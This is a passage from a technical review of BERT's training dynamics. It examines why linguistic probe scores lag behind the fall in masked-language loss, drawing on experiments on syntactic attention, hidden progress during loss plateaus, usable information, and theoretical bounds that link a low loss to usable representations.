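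BERT's loss plateaued until about step 5,000, then fell quickly. Its losses on the different clones stayed about the same as one another until about step 6,000, so the early gains seem to come from structure that all the clones share, and only later gains seem to depend on larger combinations. Rende and colleagues saw a similar order in BERT on Wikipedia text and in a small left-to-right model.

A much simpler model shows why pairs might come first. Suppose each token is a single number $x_j$, and a network with two of these simplified layers predicts $x_0$ from the others. Let $e$ be the prediction error, $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ the weights of the two layers, and $\lambda_k = \sum_l A^{(1)}_{kl} x_l$ the output of the first layer before squaring. For one example, the weights change at the rates

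$$\dot{A}^{(2)}_{0j} = e\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2), \qquad \dot{A}^{(1)}_{kl} = 2e\,A^{(2)}_{0k}\,\lambda_k\,x_l$$

If all weights start close to zero, the second layer can still change quickly, because $x_j$ reaches it through a connection that bypasses the first layer. The first layer changes slowly, because its rate of change includes both $A^{(2)}$ and $\lambda$, which are nearly zero. The model therefore learns pairwise relations first, through the direct connection, and learns three-token interactions only after the weights in both layers have grown.

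Experiments with artificial data followed this pattern. When the data contained four-token interactions, the loss of a three-layer version first levelled off at the lowest value possible using pairs of tokens, then at the lowest possible using three, before falling further. The weights changed one layer after another, starting with the last. Attention in a real BERT depends on the words, so the equations explain a tendency but don't predict how many steps it takes.

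These results do not show that grammar is learned in any one stage. Telling "girls insulted themselves" apart from "girls insulted herself" may depend mostly on one pair of words, while a fact about a person could depend on many. The simplified networks also have fixed weights for each pair of positions, so even the three-token clone can preserve some word order. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewriting may have left traces of the original texts.

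### Topic in next-sentence prediction

The next-sentence loss can fall even if the model has learned little about how sentences connect. The random segment in a false pair usually comes from a different document, so the model can often tell true pairs from false ones by whether the two segments share a topic.

*ALBERT* (2019), which introduced the model of that name, tests how far this shortcut goes by comparing three versions of the same small ALBERT. One was trained without a sentence-level task, one with next-sentence prediction, and one with ALBERT's usual sentence-order task. Chance accuracy on both tasks is 50%.

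| Sentence-level training | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did very well on its own task but no better than the untrained control at predicting segment order. Swapped segments still share a topic, so a classifier that checks only for a shared topic gives the same answer in either order. The model trained on order transferred much better, with 78.9% accuracy on next-sentence prediction.

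Topic cues could account for most of the fall in the NSP loss. A classifier that always gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.905 and was right 90.5% of the time would have a loss of 0.31 nats, compared with 0.693 for an even guess. *ALBERT* also argues that learning topics overlaps with masked-token prediction, since both can use the words that occur in a passage. This overlap would help explain why BERT's two losses began to fall at about the same time.

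The accuracies come from fully trained models, so they don't show what a network had learned by step 100. But since a fully trained model could not judge sentence order, the first fall in BERT's NSP loss probably didn't depend on that ability.

### What each kind of learning offers a probe

A probe should improve as the loss falls only if the network has learned something that helps separate the probe's labels. The pairings in this table are inferred from what the labels require, not measured.

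| What the network has learned | Example | Labels it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | "the" is common | Very few, since a probe can already recognise common words in an untrained network |
| Which words occur together | "store" makes "milk" more likely | Topic, and to some extent sentiment and types of named entity |
| The order of nearby words | A noun often follows "a gallon of" | Part of speech for words such as "milk", which can be a noun or a verb, and short dependencies |
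| Longer contexts and larger combinations | A pronoun refers to someone named two clauses earlier | Coreference, relations between clauses and inference |

The first row gives the simplest explanation of the lag. Between steps 100 and 1,000, BERT's loss could fall mainly because the model learns token frequencies, which would barely help on any of the nine probes. The later rows are consistent with the slower progress on coreference and relations between clauses.

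Other parts of the timetable fit less well. If BERT learns which words occur together before it learns their order, topic probes should improve before part-of-speech probes. In the lag study, both improved mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although the topic probe's task was harder because it had to identify a message's topic from each token's vector.

The DecBERT timetable creates a bigger difficulty. Luo and colleagues used the same batch size, warm-up length and peak learning rate as the lag study, yet their BERT gained nothing from word order until about step 8,000, when the lag study's part-of-speech probe had already made most of its progress. The two runs may have had different timetables, since they used different text and only the lag study trained on next-sentence prediction. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also describe a steady fall in the losses, with no plateau. Alternatively,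 a network's hidden vectors might contain information about order before its predictions benefit from it. Part-of-speech scores might also improve without order, perhaps because words that occur in similar passages develop similar vectors. Probing the BERT without position embeddings throughout training would test this last idea, because its gains could not come from word order.

No published study appears to have tracked all these kinds of learning alongside linguistic probes in one run. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that researchers are still piecing together why networks learn simple patterns first. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found that a smooth overall loss can hide sudden gains in separate skills. These gains became visible only when they split the loss by type of example. In BERT, a similar split could separate masked tokens that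 frequency alone predicts from those that require topic, neighbouring words or a longer context.

The closest test of the frequency explanation comes from Panigrahi and colleagues, who trained a four-layer BERT on an artificial language. Grammar rules generate its sentences from only three different tokens, so a model gains little by learning frequencies or topics. The loss hardly changed during the first 5% of training and then dropped rapidly. By the middle of that drop, at about step 1,000 of 8,000, probes for the grammatical categories had passed 95% of their final accuracy. Grammar and loss thus improved together when the network had few easier patterns to learn, as the frequency explanation predicts. However, the comparison with BERT on English is loose. These probes could combine vectors from different positions, which makes them more powerful than the linear probes in the lag study,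 and reaching 95% of the final accuracy reflects less learning if the untrained network already scored well.

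## Experiments that alter training to separate loss from grammar

Most of the evidence comes from observing models as they train, which can't show whether gains in grammar depend on the earlier fall in loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues changed the training itself by rewarding or penalising a grammatical pattern inside BERT. On artificial tasks, other teams have trained networks whose internal features improve while the loss stays flat, which is the reverse of the lag seen in pretraining.

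### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT mixes information between tokens through attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens in the sequence, and the token's new vector draws most on the tokens with the largest weights. In trained BERTs, some heads put much of a word's attention weight on a word grammatically related to it. In "he bought a gallon of milk", one head might link "gallon" to "bought", since "gallon" is the verb's object, while another links "a" to "gallon". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

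They measured it by reading a parse of the sentence directly off the attention weights. For word $x_i$, head $h$ in layer $l$ picks the partner

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\, \max\big(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\, \alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\big)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ puts on word $j$. For each type of grammatical relation, the team kept the head that picked the right partner most often. The share of words for which these heads find the right partner is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which the team computed on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. The method trains no classifier, so a high score can't come from a probe that worked out the grammar for itself. A low score is less informative, because the network may store grammar somewhere other than in single heads.

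To date sudden changes in a curve $f$, Chen and colleagues looked for its sharpest bend:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\, \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose UAS is 10% at step 15,000, 12% at step 20,000 and 40% at step 25,000. With $\Delta$ set to 5,000 steps, the value at step 20,000 is the later gain of 28 points minus the earlier gain of 2, or 26 points. Step 20,000 is the break if no other step has a higher value. For a sudden fall in loss, the sign has to be reversed. A loss can fall for thousands of steps before it bends sharply, so the break can come later than the onset.

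### Syntactic attention, then BLiMP

In three ordinary BERT runs, the loss plateaued, then dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS and fine-tuned scores on most GLUE tasks spiked at the start of this drop. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop. Accuracy on a few kinds of BLiMP pair dipped when UAS spiked.

BLiMP uses no probe, so a weak probe can't explain why accuracy trails the start of the drop in loss. But this delay differs from the one Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found. These runs used much longer sequences, so by step 20,000 they had processed up to 2.6 billion tokens, against 133 million for the lag study's BERTs at step 10,000, and the first fall in loss was long over. These runs also seem to have learned slowly. In the five runs for which Sellam and colleagues released checkpoints, UAS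 had already plateaued by step 20,000, and most of the rise in BLiMP accuracy seems to have come by then too.

Since accuracy can make steady progress look like a jump, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. They replaced UAS with the average attention on the correct partner, and BLiMP accuracy with the acceptable sentence's share of the pair's combined probability,

$$\frac{p}{p+\bar{p}}$$

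where $p$ belongs to the acceptable sentence and $\bar{p}$ to the unacceptable one. Both breaks remained. They also remained when the team plotted the curves against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large updates doesn't explain them.

### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

Comparisons between finished models don't support the idea that BLiMP accuracy depends on syntactic attention, although the order of events during training suggests it does. Across the 25 BERTs that Sellam and colleagues released, UAS did not correlate with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that scores on syntactic probes did not explain BLiMP accuracy across different models.

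Chen and colleagues therefore manipulated syntactic attention during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j) $$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, as identified by an automatic parser. For $x_i$ and each word in $D(x_i)$, $\gamma$ adds the largest attention weight that any head assigns in one direction to the largest in the other. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between these words and a negative one rewards it. Because $\gamma$ covers every head, moving a link from one head to another doesn't avoid the penalty.

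The table gives averages over three seeds. The losses are MLM losses without the added term.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
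| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

At 100,000 steps, ranking the models by loss gives the wrong order for grammar. The promoted model has by far the highest loss but matches the ordinary model on BLiMP. The suppressed model's loss is 0.37 nats lower than the promoted model's, but its BLiMP accuracy is seven points lower. With only three seeds, that accuracy gap is about twice its standard error. By 300,000 steps, it grows to 15 points, or nearly three standard errors.

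Another comparison holds the loss almost constant. The suppressed model at 300,000 steps and the ordinary model at 100,000 steps are almost indistinguishable by loss (1.76 and 1.77) and by fine-tuned GLUE score (0.73 and 0.74), but their BLiMP accuracies are 0.62 and 0.74.

At 100,000 steps, ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by GLUE score. The loss is less likely to reflect differences in grammar, probably because so few masked tokens depend on grammar.

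The penalty also reduced attention to nearby words, which often include a word's grammatical partner, so some of the suppressed models' BLiMP errors could come from making less use of local context in general. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may have affected something closely tied to syntactic attention. In their favour, the BLiMP break still followed the UAS spike when they shifted the spike's timing. Their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar seems slightly too strong, since the suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing.

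Syntactic attention may also matter more while a model is learning than afterwards. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in a finished GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects. After "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits the subject and "dusty" fits the other noun. They scored the model's choice between two such words as

$$\sigma = \frac{P(c_s \mid x) - P(c_s \mid x_d)}{P(c_s \mid x_s) - P(c_s \mid x_d)}$$

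where $c_s$ is the word that fits the subject, $x$ is the full sentence, $x_s$ is "The woman is" and $x_d$ is "The window is". A score of 1 means that the model treats the woman as the subject, and a score of 0 means that it treats the window as the subject. Forcing all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still usually favoured the true subject. The effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, although a broader measure based on every possible next word did show a difference. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may be left over from an earlier stage when they mattered more. They couldn't check, because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints.

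### Suppression at the start of training

With syntactic attention suppressed, BERT's loss dropped sharply at about step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. The usual gains in grammar did not appear, as there was no clear spike in UAS or jump in BLiMP accuracy. This is the closest anyone has come to deliberately making BERT's gains in grammar lag behind its drop in loss.

Chen and colleagues think that the suppressed model was learning to use more distant words. To test this, they hid everything except short stretches of text, of different lengths, around a masked word. The model's predictions improved first for the longest stretches and then for progressively shorter ones. Each improvement was abrupt, but these separate changes weren't visible in the average loss, which fell smoothly.

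The team then tested whether a model would benefit from learning this other strategy first by suppressing syntactic attention for different lengths of time before removing the penalty. Removing the penalty at step 3,000 made the UAS spike earlier and higher, and lowered the loss at 100,000 steps from 1.77 to 1.75. By 300,000 steps, the loss was 1.55 with or without the early suppression. The early gain may be slightly inflated, because the team chose 3,000 steps from several settings based on the loss at 100,000 steps.

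Longer suppression delayed and weakened the UAS spike until there was no clear spike. The worst results on the loss, GLUE and BLiMP came from removing the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the suppressed model's own drop in loss. Chen and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete. If so, an early improvement in loss can sometimes hinder grammar learning.

### Progress that the loss does not show

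Sparse parity is a task designed so that a partial solution does no better than chance. Each example has $n$ inputs that are either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, which the network has to identify. If three inputs matter and the network has found two, it still predicts the label correctly only half the time, because the third flips the answer at random.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the weights on the relevant inputs were growing during the flat period. The gradient was slightly larger for these inputs than for the others, and repeated updates amplified the difference. The loss visibly improved only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

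A simplified network makes the delay easy to calculate. It divides the inputs into $k$ groups, each containing one relevant input, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. If every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights all follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}, \qquad \text{so for } k=3,\quad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

while the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. With three groups of 100 inputs, the error rate stays above 49% until $w$ passes 3, which happens at $t = 2/3$. The error then falls almost to zero by the time $t$ reaches 1. The relevant weights have therefore tripled before the network does noticeably better than guessing. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the network spends nearly all its training time in this state. The effect depends on the design of the network, though, and some wide networks with polynomial activations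 showed no plateau at all.

Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, used a test closer to a linear probe. Kumar froze a small network's hidden features at successive points in training and fitted new output weights to them, to measure how well the features could predict the target. In one simulated task, the refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455 within 200 updates, averaged over 50 runs, while the network's own loss stayed near 1. Kumar also proved that features can improve in this way for another family of targets, because the weights start so small that they can turn towards the relevant inputs without much effect on the output. The proof assumes idealised data and exact gradients, so it doesn't carry over to BERT, but it shows that a probe-like measure can improve before the loss.

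The same order occurs in transformers, the type of network BERT is. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers in a list and tracked the share of attention that fell on the two numbers needed for each answer. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely moved.

They also changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings from a trained one, it learned the rest of the task without a significant plateau. Supplying the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, did not help. Slow learning of attention was therefore a cause of the plateau in this task.

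Gopalani and Hu also found one feature of these plateaus in real language models, where the hidden vectors of different tokens became almost parallel early in training. In several Pythia models, the vectors' average cosine similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. If BERT's vectors also become almost parallel at first, that would fit the large early shifts in the probes' subspaces. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models were often repeating a single token at this stage, and a linear probe can ignore a component that all vectors share.

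In all these studies, the researchers knew what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers usually derive a measure of hidden progress from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nobody has a comparably complete account of how BERT handles English grammar, so flat probe scores before step 1,000 can't rule out progress that the probes don't detect.

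### Structure that arrives with the drop

In other tasks, structure and loss change together. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains a transformer to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Scores for the attention heads that do this stayed near their random baseline during the loss plateau and rose exactly when the loss dropped. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses sequences in which each token depends on three groups of earlier positions. All the heads first attended to the most informative group, and individual heads later moved to the others. At each stage, the model simultaneously learned which positions to attend to and how to use the information there.

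The example closest to BERT's own training is a BERT that fills in missing numbers. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) gave a four-layer BERT 7-by-7 matrices with about 30% of the entries hidden. The matrices had rank two, so the visible entries constrained the hidden ones. The loss was the mean squared error over all entries, visible and hidden.

Within 1,000 steps, the model had learned to copy the visible entries and predict zero for the rest. Its error on hidden entries was 0.224, almost exactly the 2/9 expected from always predicting zero. Replacing every attention pattern with a uniform average at step 4,000 did not change this error. The loss then dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. In the finished model, the error on hidden entries was about 0.013, and many heads attended to the same row or column as the entry they were processing. Making attention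 uniform in this model raised the error to 0.218.

If the untrained network's outputs are near zero, copying the visible entries accounts for about 70% of the total fall in loss on this task, even though copying requires no attention and gives no information about the hidden entries. Most of that fall therefore came long before the model could do what the task was meant to teach, which is a small version of the lag seen in pretraining.

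The token embeddings, which represent the numbers, had nearly reached their final arrangement before the drop. The position embeddings began to group entries by column only after it, in checkpoints from step 20,000 onwards. Linear probes of a finished 12-layer version recovered information about each entry's row and about the hidden values. Gopalani and colleagues did not run these probes throughout training, so the evidence that useful structure arrived with the drop comes mainly from the attention heads.

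### Whether the early fall in loss causes the later gains

The order in which loss falls and structure and ability emerge depends on the task, and researchers can change it by intervening in training. When they suppressed syntactic attention, loss fell sharply, but the model didn't learn the usual grammar. Promoting syntactic attention produced normal BLiMP accuracy with a high loss, so neither low loss nor good grammar guarantees the other. In the addition task, strengthening the right attention made the loss drop earlier.

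These results make it risky to conclude from the lag that the loss has to fall before grammar can develop. They also don't show that the early fall is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues altered the first 3,000 steps, but they targeted attention rather than the early fall, and they did not run linear probes.

A more direct test would start BERT with the token frequencies already in its output biases, as Meister and colleagues did with translation models. That would remove much of the early fall in loss without changing the hidden layers. If the probes still began to improve at around step 1,000, this would suggest that BERT learns the frequencies first only because they are easier. If the probes improved sooner, learning the frequencies had probably been delaying them, and if they improved later, it had probably been helping.

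## When a low loss guarantees usable representations

A short proof shows that a network could achieve perhaps a third of BERT's drop in masked-language loss while no probe could read any grammar from its final layer. Other proofs give conditions under which a low loss guarantees that simple classifiers perform well. These proofs require a loss close to the lowest achievable, so they guarantee nothing useful early in training, when BERT's probe results lag behind its loss.

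### Information and ease of extraction

BERT computes its hidden vectors from the text and nothing else, so the vectors can't contain more information about a grammatical label than the text does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. For a label $T$, a sentence $S$ and its hidden vectors $R$,

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing the other. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out, the two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence.

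*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a left-to-right model with random starting weights almost surely gives different texts different final vectors, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons across six trained models, no two texts had the same vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, but if the same is true there, BERT's vectors contain as much information about parts of speech at step 0 as at step two million, and a better probe score means only that the information has become easier to extract.

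Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available. That wouldn't help in studying the lag, since a perfect probe would score the same on every checkpoint. They suggest that future work focus on ease of extraction, but they don't define it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a limited set of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information about a label $Y$ in a vector $X$ is

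$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The first term is the lowest average loss any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without the vector, and the second is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information.

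Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. In a sparse parity task with only two inputs, both relevant, the label is the product of the inputs, and together they contain one bit of information about it. But a linear probe can't do better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If a hidden layer multiplies the inputs, the usable information rises to one bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds nothing to its content but makes it far easier to use.

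Codelength is closely related to usable information. For $n$ labelled tokens, the data part of the codelength is roughly $n$ times $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ bits. The remaining bits describe the probe and are not included in the definition of usable information.

The MLM loss also fits this scheme. It measures how well one particular classifier, BERT's output layer, predicts one kind of label, the hidden token. When the loss falls, the hidden token has become easier for that layer to predict, but the definition doesn't require the token's part of speech to become easier to predict too.

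### A low loss with a constant final vector

A BERT can have weights that make its final vector the same, $h_0$, for every token in every text. Each layer ends by multiplying the vector's entries by learned factors and adding learned offsets. If the final layer's factors are all zero, only its offsets remain.

This model makes the same prediction at every gap. Let $W_v$ be the output weights for token $v$, and set the token's output bias to

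$$b_v = \ln u(v) - W_v \cdot h_0$$

where $u(v)$ is the token's share of the corpus. Its score is then $W_v \cdot h_0 + b_v = \ln u(v)$. The exponentials of these scores are the shares themselves, which already add up to one, so the model predicts the unigram distribution. Its loss is therefore $H(u)$, the entropy of that distribution and the lowest loss possible without context.

We can estimate the loss of a model that has learned only token frequencies by assuming that a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, an idealised form of Zipf's law. This loss equals the entropy of the token distribution, which is about 7.27 nats for a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, compared with 10.33 for giving every token equal probability. The difference of 3.06 nats is about 34% of the total fall from 10.33 to the finished BERT's loss of 1.38.

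A linear probe on the final layer receives $h_0$ for every token, so it gives every token the same label scores. It does best by assigning each label a probability equal to that label's frequency. It could do this without the vector, so the usable information is zero. It therefore always predicts the most common label. If nouns were the most common of 51 tags and made up 20% of tokens, the probe would have an accuracy of 20% and a macro-F1 of about 0.7%.

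The next-sentence loss can be used to check whether real networks resemble this one. A network that produces a constant vector gives the same answer for every pair of segments, so its next-sentence loss can't fall below 0.693 nats. In the lag study, the next-sentence loss also began to fall at about step 100. Unless that fall only corrected random differences in the starting scores, the networks had already begun to tell some pairs apart.

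The exact constant is also an extreme case. Suppose instead that the final vector is $h_0 + \varepsilon g(x)$, where $g(x)$ contains grammatical information that a linear probe can read. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the loss approaches $H(u)$, but a probe can multiply its weights by $1/\varepsilon$ and read $g(x)$ as well as before. The argument therefore applies to nearly constant vectors only if something limits the probe's weights, such as a penalty on large weights, a short training run or limited numerical precision. Codelength makes this limit explicit, because Voita and Titov's version assigns a longer code to probes with large weights.

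### The help a probe gets from the input embeddings

The probes in the lag study could also use each token's input embedding, so they could memorise words even if the final vector were constant, as they can on an untrained network. Their scores would then start well above chance and stay flat while the loss fell.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much a word's identity reveals on its own. They trained neural-network probes on a multilingual BERT and on two kinds of embedding that ignore context: simple embeddings learned only from the labelled data, and fastText embeddings learned from a larger amount of raw text. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about English labels, in bits.

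| Label | No input | Simple word embedding | fastText embedding | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Type of dependency | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The fastText embeddings removed 89% of the uncertainty about parts of speech and 78% about dependencies, although for dependencies the probe's input included both the word and the word it depends on. Part-of-speech scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a network uses context. In six of the eleven languages tested, probes did no better on BERT than on fastText for parts of speech. Perfect probes couldn't produce this result, because BERT's vectors also determine which word is present. Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to limited training data, which makes it a good example of information that is present but hard to extract.

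A better measure of progress would be how much information the upper layers add when the probe is already given the word. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. It is zero when the final vector is constant, even if the probe scores well using the embeddings.

### Hidden vectors collapse, then expand

Real models go through something similar to the constant-vector example, though less extreme. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked how many directions the hidden vectors use. They took the final-layer vector of the last token in each of 15,000 passages, found the principal directions in which these vectors differ, and calculated

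$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If the vectors vary equally along two directions, RankMe is 2. If one of the two accounts for 90% of the variance, it is about 1.4.

Li and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. RankMe fell rapidly during the learning-rate warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank, while the loss fell almost steadily. At step 1,000, the larger OLMo-2 still produced repetitive text that ignored its context. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late decline in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a different measure of dimension.

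RankMe depends only on shares of variance, so halving every difference between the vectors leaves it unchanged. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the vectors are nearly constant, and even nearly identical vectors could have a high RankMe. The almost parallel vectors that Gopalani and Hu found early in Pythia and OLMo training are closer to the constant-vector example.

The collapse may be stronger in some layers than in others. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured RankMe by layer for eight tasks and four model sizes, and found the deepest collapse near the output in all 32 combinations. If the same happened in BERT, the lower layers would be more useful for probing at that stage. This could help explain why the probes in the lag study shifted towards lower layers between steps 100 and 1,000.

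A high rank also does not show that the useful information is easy to extract. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a science quiz with four options per question. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, a one-billion-parameter Pythia's accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 22.5%, slightly below chance. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%. During training, higher SciQ accuracy went with lower RankMe, with a correlation of −0.76 for this model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the output weights had high rank in many models that performed poorly.

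To explain the sequence, Li and colleagues analysed a model whose hidden vectors are a linear function of its input. The strength $\sigma_k$ of each direction changes at a rate

$$\left|\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt}\right| = \eta\,|g_k|\,\sigma_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ depends on the prediction errors. At the start, the commonest tokens have the most influence on $g_k$, so the model learns to separate them first. Directions that are already strong also change faster. The vectors then spread out as predictions for common tokens become more confident, and rarer tokens separate later, partly by reusing the strongest directions.

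The late contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the hidden vectors had nearly as many dimensions as there were tokens. Neither exception applies to BERT, which has very unequal token frequencies and only 768 dimensions for 30,522 tokens. But Li and colleagues studied only left-to-right models, and their simplified model treats each input separately and can't show when grammar becomes easier to extract.

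### A bound for tasks that resemble sentence completion

The constant-vector model has a much higher loss than a finished BERT. As the loss approaches its minimum, a model can ignore less of the context. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) turned this into a guarantee for text classification.

Classification can be treated as sentence completion. If "This movie is" is added to the end of a film review, a good language model should give "good" a higher probability after a favourable review and "boring" a higher probability after an unfavourable one. A classifier can give positive weights to words of praise and negative weights to words of criticism, then add up their weighted probabilities, which makes it a linear function of the model's predictions.

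Suppose such a classifier could achieve a loss of at most $\tau$ by reading the *true* next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than $B$. Let $\epsilon$ be the gap between the language model's loss and the lowest possible loss. The best linear classifier that reads the model's own probabilities then has a loss of at most

$$\ell_{\mathcal{T}} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

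Here $\gamma$ describes how well the pretraining text covers the texts to be classified. It is 1 if the two have the same distribution, and 0.001 if the texts to be classified make up a thousandth of the pretraining text.

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that when the model's probabilities replace the true ones, the square of the change in the classifier's score on a text is at most $2B^2$ times the model's excess loss on that text. Averaged over the pretraining text, the squared change is at most $2B^2\epsilon$. In the worst case, all of the excess loss falls on the task's texts, so the bound for the task is divided by $\gamma$. The classification loss can't change by more than the score does, so its average change is at most the square root of the task's bound.

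This guarantee covers the model's predicted probabilities, but a probe uses its hidden vectors. Saunshi and colleagues extend the guarantee to hidden vectors by assuming a particular relation between these vectors and the sum that turns scores into probabilities. Under that assumption, the hidden vector is exactly linearly related to the average of all tokens' output weights, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The relation was only approximate in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared length of these averages unexplained.

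The hidden vectors nevertheless worked better than the theory can explain. On sentences from film reviews, a linear classifier reached 87.5% accuracy from GPT-2's hidden vectors, 83.3% from the weighted averages and 82.6% from the probabilities of about 30 relevant words. Fine-tuning reached 91.4%.

Saunshi and colleagues left the analysis of BERT for future work. Part-of-speech tagging could plausibly meet their condition, since a masked position where nouns are probable usually contains a noun. It is harder to see how coreference would. The probes in the lag study also use vectors for visible words, while the MLM loss mostly measures predictions of words hidden from BERT.

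### Predictions that leave the hidden vectors undetermined

A guarantee for hidden vectors is harder to prove because very different vectors can produce the same predictions. The output layer converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score therefore doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 for "good" and 1 for "bad" give the same odds as −8 and −9.

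Wu, Lee and Ge, in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, show how this can break the link between loss and performance on another task. Their classifier counts a word only if its score $z_j$ exceeds a threshold $b_j$:

$$f = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, z_j - b_j)$$

If the model lowers all its scores far enough, no word reaches its threshold and $f$ is always zero, but the predictions and the loss stay the same.

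Retraining the classifier with lower thresholds would fix this if the shift were the same for every text. A shift that varies between texts is more serious, because no fixed threshold can correct for it. A linear classifier that subtracts the score for "bad" from the score for "good" avoids the problem, because any shift common to both scores cancels out.

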